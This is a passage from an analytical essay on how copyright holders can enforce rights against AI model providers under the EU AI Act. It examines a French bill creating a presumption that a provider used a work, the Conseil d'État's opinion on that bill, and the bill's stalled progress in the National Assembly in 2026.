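The magazine whose article a crawler copied despite its opt-out could complain to the Office, and the provider would have to tell only the Office how it had filtered its data. The provider could not refuse by citing trade secrets, but if it had removed the article, it could show this without publishing its methods. The task force also hoped that the procedure would lead to voluntary mediation. The Office could not award damages or rule on copyright infringement, but if it found that the provider had breached the AI Act, the magazine could use that finding in a later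 court case.

The scheme is sensible, but its legal basis is uneven.

| Article of the AI Act | How the task force uses it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 75(1) | Gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over model providers | Gives the Office such powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model |
| 85 | Lets rights holders complain to the authority that supervises model providers | Lets anyone complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority", which the Act defines as a national authority |
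| 88 | Makes the Office responsible for supervising model providers and lets it request information | Gives the Commission exclusive power over model providers, exercised through the Office, and lets national authorities ask it to act |
| 91 | Lets the Office request documents and information | Lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance |

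The task force's argument leaves out Article 89(2), which deals with complaints about model providers. It gives "downstream providers", meaning companies that build an AI model into their own AI systems, the right to complain. A novelist does not qualify, but a newspaper that offers readers a search tool built on a large language model might, although the provision was probably not written to protect the newspaper's copyright.

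The Regulation probably allows rights holders to send information to the AI Office, and the Office to act on it, without requiring the Office to deal with their complaints. The task force could reply that Article 85 covers any infringement of "this Regulation", which includes Article 53. But if Article 85 already allowed everyone to complain to the Office about model providers, the special right for downstream providers would add little.

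Rights holders may also be able to act indirectly, by complaining to a national authority under Article 85. That authority could then ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers. But it may do so only where it needs help with its own tasks, and it could reply that supervising models is not one of them.

The task force doubted that the Office could handle complaints from rights holders in 27 member states without far more resources. It therefore suggested delegating some or all of this work to national authorities, depending on where the complainant is located, but acknowledged the need to check whether existing law allowed this. The Commission's exclusive power is a serious obstacle. National authorities could probably receive complaints and pass them on, but letting them decide cases would require changing the law.

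The AI Office can investigate without a complaint from a rights holder. Article 91 lets it request information, as it did in August 2026, and does not limit those requests to the formal check that the task force had in mind for the first stage. The Office could ask, for example, how a crawler treats opt-outs or where a dataset came from.

The Commission can also order a provider to comply with Article 53, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or giving misleading answers. But the Act requires the Commission not to disclose trade secrets and other confidential information. Unless the Commission publishes a decision, the magazine may never learn what the provider told the Office about its article.

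## Does protecting creators hold back European AI, and what if transparency fails?

Bensamoun argues that enforcing copyright helps European AI because AI companies and rights holders both need a licensing market, which cannot develop unless authors can enforce their rights. To work around the lack of transparency, she and Julie Groffe-Charrier proposed in June 2025 that a provider be presumed to have used a work once evidence makes this plausible. The French Senate unanimously passed a bill along these lines in April 2026, but it is not law because the National Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November.

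### Regulation and innovation

In *Tous les acteurs ont intérêt*, an interview with a French legal weekly, Bensamoun (2025) finds it odd to treat the AI Act as opposed to innovation. The EU adopted the Act under its powers to build the single market, which is an economic aim. Foreign companies must follow the same rules to sell in Europe. If the law stays unclear, she expects more lawsuits, as in the United States, or settlements that do nothing to help a market develop.

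After the Senate vote, Bensamoun (2026) put the point about competition more sharply in an editorial, *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition*. She argues that rights without a judicial remedy benefit only the companies that can afford to ignore them. Anthropic, for example, trained its Claude models on millions of pirated books and, as The Rio Times reports, settled the American litigation over them for $1.5 billion, a liability few start-ups could risk.

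This is a strong argument for clear rules, but not necessarily for strict ones, since a law that plainly allowed all training would also remove the uncertainty. The same rules also burden French companies more than American ones, because an American company can launch late in Europe or stay away, while a French one can hardly leave its home market. Bensamoun's case therefore depends on her other claim, that AI companies would gain from paying for content.

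### A licensing market based on consent

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier considered several ways to organise payment. One was a "compensated exception", which would let companies use works without permission but require them to pay. They preferred ordinary contracts, which rights holders would negotiate themselves or, if they wished, through an organisation that licenses many members' works together. Rights holders already felt dispossessed, and the two authors did not want to take away their right to refuse as well.

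The price would vary with the size of the company and the planned use. Payment would normally be proportional, though a lump sum might be useful at first. Intermediaries would assemble catalogues of data and sign licences on the rights holders' behalf, so that companies would not have to negotiate with huge numbers of authors. The parties would also have to settle payment for past use.

Adjusting prices to company size partly addresses the worry that paid data would favour the richest developers. But under this model, a publisher could still charge a start-up the full price or refuse to sell to it.

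Few AI companies and rights holders have signed licences, even though both may stand to gain. Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, reported to the National Assembly's culture committee that licences were almost non-existent outside the press. Le Monde had signed with OpenAI in March 2024, and Agence France-Presse with Mistral in January 2025. The French government brought AI companies and rights holders together for five plenary and forty bilateral meetings from June to November 2025, but they did not agree on payment. A company may well benefit from good data, but it has less reason to pay if it can use the data for free. The senators behind the presumption bill blamed the companies' broad reading of the text and data mining exception.

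### The shortage of human data

Bensamoun also thought that AI companies would soon need rights holders more. She said in the February 2025 interview that recent models were stagnating because developers had already used the data on the web, and that training on AI-generated data made models degenerate. She said high-quality cultural and press content would improve models' performance and reduce their errors.

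The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of early 2025, especially in mathematics and programming. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers pass a check. This training does not require new novels or newspapers.

Her claim about synthetic data was also too broad. She relied on a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that the models deteriorated. The paper shows the risk of using generated data indiscriminately, but developers can select such data carefully and mix it with human work. The summary of the 2025 report is easier to defend, since it says only that better data improves AI performance.

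Some evidence supports that narrower claim. Maurel cites a 2025 paper by Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj that tested whether models could fill in missing names in passages from books. Models did better on books that were available in a pirated dataset. This shows that a book is valuable for answering questions about that book, but it is much weaker evidence of the book's value to a model's general ability. News is probably the strongest case for licensing, because no model can work out today's events from old data. Publishers still have something to sell, but they have less bargaining power than Bensamoun's argument implied.

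### From transparency to proof

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier considered transparency insufficient even before the Commission published its template. Rights holders who could not prove that their works had been used could not sue effectively or negotiate from a position of strength.

The two authors proposed a "toolkit" of legal measures to fill the gap. Before any lawsuit, the parties could agree on a non-binding charter for negotiations, and an AI mediator could pass information between them in confidence. For disputes that reach court, the proposed toolkit included class actions, orders to disclose evidence and the presumption of use.

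The limits of the final template strengthened the case for such measures. On 12 December 2025 six senators filed *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’exploitation des contenus culturels* (Darcos, Evren and colleagues, 2025), a bill to introduce the presumption. In its explanatory statement, they credit the CSPLA report with the idea and accept that France cannot rewrite the AI Act, but argue that it can decide how people prove their case in French courts. If the bill did not lead to fair revenue sharing, they planned to propose a tax on AI providers' French turnover.

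The bill would add Article L. 331-4-1 to the French Intellectual Property Code. Under the version in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court hearing a civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if an "indice" (clue) made such use plausible. The clue could relate to the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

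Article 1382 of the Civil Code already allows French judges to infer facts from clues, but the clues must be serious, precise and consistent. The bill would lower this threshold and require the judge to draw the inference. It is also more generous to authors than the summary of Bensamoun's report, which made the presumption depend on "serious indications".

### A novelist goes to court

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to continue a scene from a French novel, and it reproduces two pages almost word for word. The novelist sues the provider in France.

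1. She shows that she owns the rights and that the chatbot's answer matches her text. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an advisory opinion on the bill, lists generated answers among the possible clues, along with expert reports, scientific articles and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. A single clue can be enough.
2. The judge decides whether the match makes it plausible that the provider used the novel. Two pages of nearly identical text are hard to explain otherwise.
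3. The provider must now prove that it did not use the novel. It can search its training data, or ask the court to appoint an expert who would examine the data while protecting trade secrets. If the search finds the two pages on a fan site but no copy of the book, the provider has shown that it never had the whole novel, but also that it copied part of it.
4. If the provider cannot rebut the presumption, the court treats the novel as used.

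The presumption establishes that the provider used the novel, but not that it infringed copyright, and the provider can still rely on the text and data mining exception. That defence should fail if the provider took the novel from a pirate library. But if the publisher had put the text online without an opt-out, the novelist could prove use and still receive nothing.

Darcos and colleagues also mention two clues that would be much weaker than copied pages: output in an author's style, and even an analysis of a work. A model can analyse a famous novel after training only on reviews and encyclopaedia articles about it. If judges accepted such an analysis as enough, the presumption would apply to almost every well-known book.

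### Objections and replies

Opponents object that the bill reverses the burden of proof, and one amendment in the Assemblée nationale described it as a presumption of guilt. In her editorial, Bensamoun replies that a rebuttable presumption only changes what the claimant has to prove, since the author must still establish a fact from which use ordinarily follows. She is right about the opening of the case. Once the judge accepts that fact, however, the provider loses on the question of use if the remaining evidence is inconclusive, whereas today the author would lose. Critics are right that this is a substantial change, but it is the change the bill is meant to make.

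*Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) made a more modest proposal, to raise the threshold from a single clue to a set of consistent and serious ones. Thevenot called the standard of proof particularly low and warned of unfounded lawsuits against French and European developers. The committee did not adopt her amendment, which would have brought the bill closer to Article 1382 and to the wording of Bensamoun's report. The novelist with two copied pages could still have sued under it, especially if she could produce several such passages.

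Another objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Bensamoun finds this contradictory from companies that rely on the text and data mining exception. To use the exception, they must show that they had lawful access and respected opt-outs, and she thinks they cannot do this without knowing their data. She adds that Article 53 of the AI Act already requires them to document that data.

Her reply works well for a company that has kept its training data and can search it, but less well for older models, because the Article 53 duties have applied only since August 2025 and the bill would cover lawsuits already under way. The documentation is also less detailed than she suggests. A provider can record its datasets and show that its crawler obeyed robots.txt without having a list of every book it collected. Letting a court-appointed expert search the data would help if the data still exists.

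Bensamoun expects the presumption to prevent lawsuits by encouraging companies to buy licences. She compares it to Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which makes large content-sharing platforms responsible for protected works uploaded by their users unless they meet certain conditions, including best efforts to obtain permission. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Article 17 changed who was liable, whereas the presumption would only make it easier to prove that a company used a work. A company confident that the exception covers its use has little reason to buy a licence, even if that use is known. The presumption would put more pressure on companies that used pirated copies or ignored opt-outs.

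Industry opposition grew as the November debate approached. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that Mistral and Afnum, a trade body for digital companies, were still fighting the bill. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, predicted more litigation and harm to French AI. Industry representatives also warned that some models could leave France, but Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) noted that they gave no examples.

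According to the Conseil d'État, the rule would apply in French courts to damage suffered in France, wherever the provider was based or had developed the model. Mistral and OpenAI would therefore face the same presumption when selling to French customers. The rule could still cost Mistral more in relative terms if the company depends more on France and has less money for lawyers.

French start-ups that build products on other companies' models have a more specific reason to worry, because the presumption would apply to them even if they never touched the training data. They could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability, but they would first have to go to court. Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly, proposed limiting the bill to model providers. He cited a Munich judgment of November 2025, *GEMA v OpenAI*, which held the model provider alone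 responsible for the memorisation of training data.

Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have exempted providers from the presumption if they already met the AI Act's transparency duties. This would have rewarded compliance, but a provider can complete the Commission's template without telling a novelist whether it used her book, and she would still have lost the presumption.

### The Conseil d'État's opinion

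In February 2026, the president of the Senate asked the Conseil d'État for its opinion on the bill. Bensamoun's editorial relies heavily on that opinion, dated 19 March.

| Bensamoun's account | The opinion |
|---|---|
| The bill creates a presumption of use, not of infringement | Agrees, and leaves the exception for the court to examine |
| The bill is constitutional | Agrees, and recommends limiting it expressly to civil cases |
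| France does not have to notify the Commission under the 2015 directive on technical rules | Agrees, because the bill concerns evidence and does not restrict AI products |
| France may set its own rules of evidence | Agrees, as long as these rules respect EU law |
| The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property makes this a positive obligation | Recalls that states must provide effective remedies and finds the bill compatible with the directive |
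| Article 47 of the EU Charter turns the power into a requirement when access to a court is at stake | Recalls that states must guarantee effective judicial protection and finds the bill compatible with the Charter |

Bensamoun reports the Conseil d'État's conclusions accurately but reads too much into its reasoning. The Conseil found that France was free to create the presumption, but did not write that EU law required it to. A state could protect access to the courts by other means, such as the disclosure orders that she and Groffe-Charrier also recommended.

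She also declares the legal challenges to the bill closed. The opinion weakens them, but it is advisory and does not bind the Constitutional Council or the Court of Justice. Lawyers continued to disagree after it appeared. In May, *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed deleting the bill's only article, using arguments from the national bar council, which pointed out that the EU had already harmonised this area of law.

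### Support outside France

Bensamoun describes international convergence as "confirmed". Her evidence is the European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, based on a report by Axel Voss, and the White House's National AI Legislative Framework of 20 March.

The resolution does support her. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026) reports that it explicitly mentions a presumption of use. This shows that the idea has political support in Europe, but the resolution is not legislation, and the Commission would have to propose a law before Parliament could vote on one.

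The claim that the two systems are converging has much weaker support on the American side. Bensamoun cites the White House framework once, without quoting it or explaining which part supports her. Three months earlier, Darcos and colleagues had described strong political pressure in the United States in favour of technology companies and against any regulation of AI. American companies also defend their training under a different doctrine, fair use.

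### The bill in Parliament

The Senate's culture committee rewrote the bill to follow the Conseil d'État's advice. It replaced "exploited" with "used", because the original term touched on the right of reproduction, which EU law defines. It also limited the presumption to civil cases, named the providers of both models and systems, and extended the rule to pending lawsuits. The Senate adopted this version unanimously on 8 April 2026.

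The National Assembly's culture committee approved the text without changes, and Maurel submitted its report on 2 June. The next stage was a debate on 11 June, when one of the smaller political groups could set the agenda. Members had tabled more than a hundred amendments by then, and Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, thought the Assembly was unlikely to reach the bill.

The Socialist group then put the bill on the agenda for its own day, 19 November. Two days before the debate, it had slipped to seventh place, as Burnod reported in *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, but the bill still faced resistance. President Macron's group, the EPR, had already tried to slow it down, and the far-right National Rally now did the same with a series of changes to the amendment, according to Burnod (2026).

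Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported the next day that the Assembly had run out of time before reaching the bill. If the Assembly eventually passes it with amendments, the Senate will have to consider it again.
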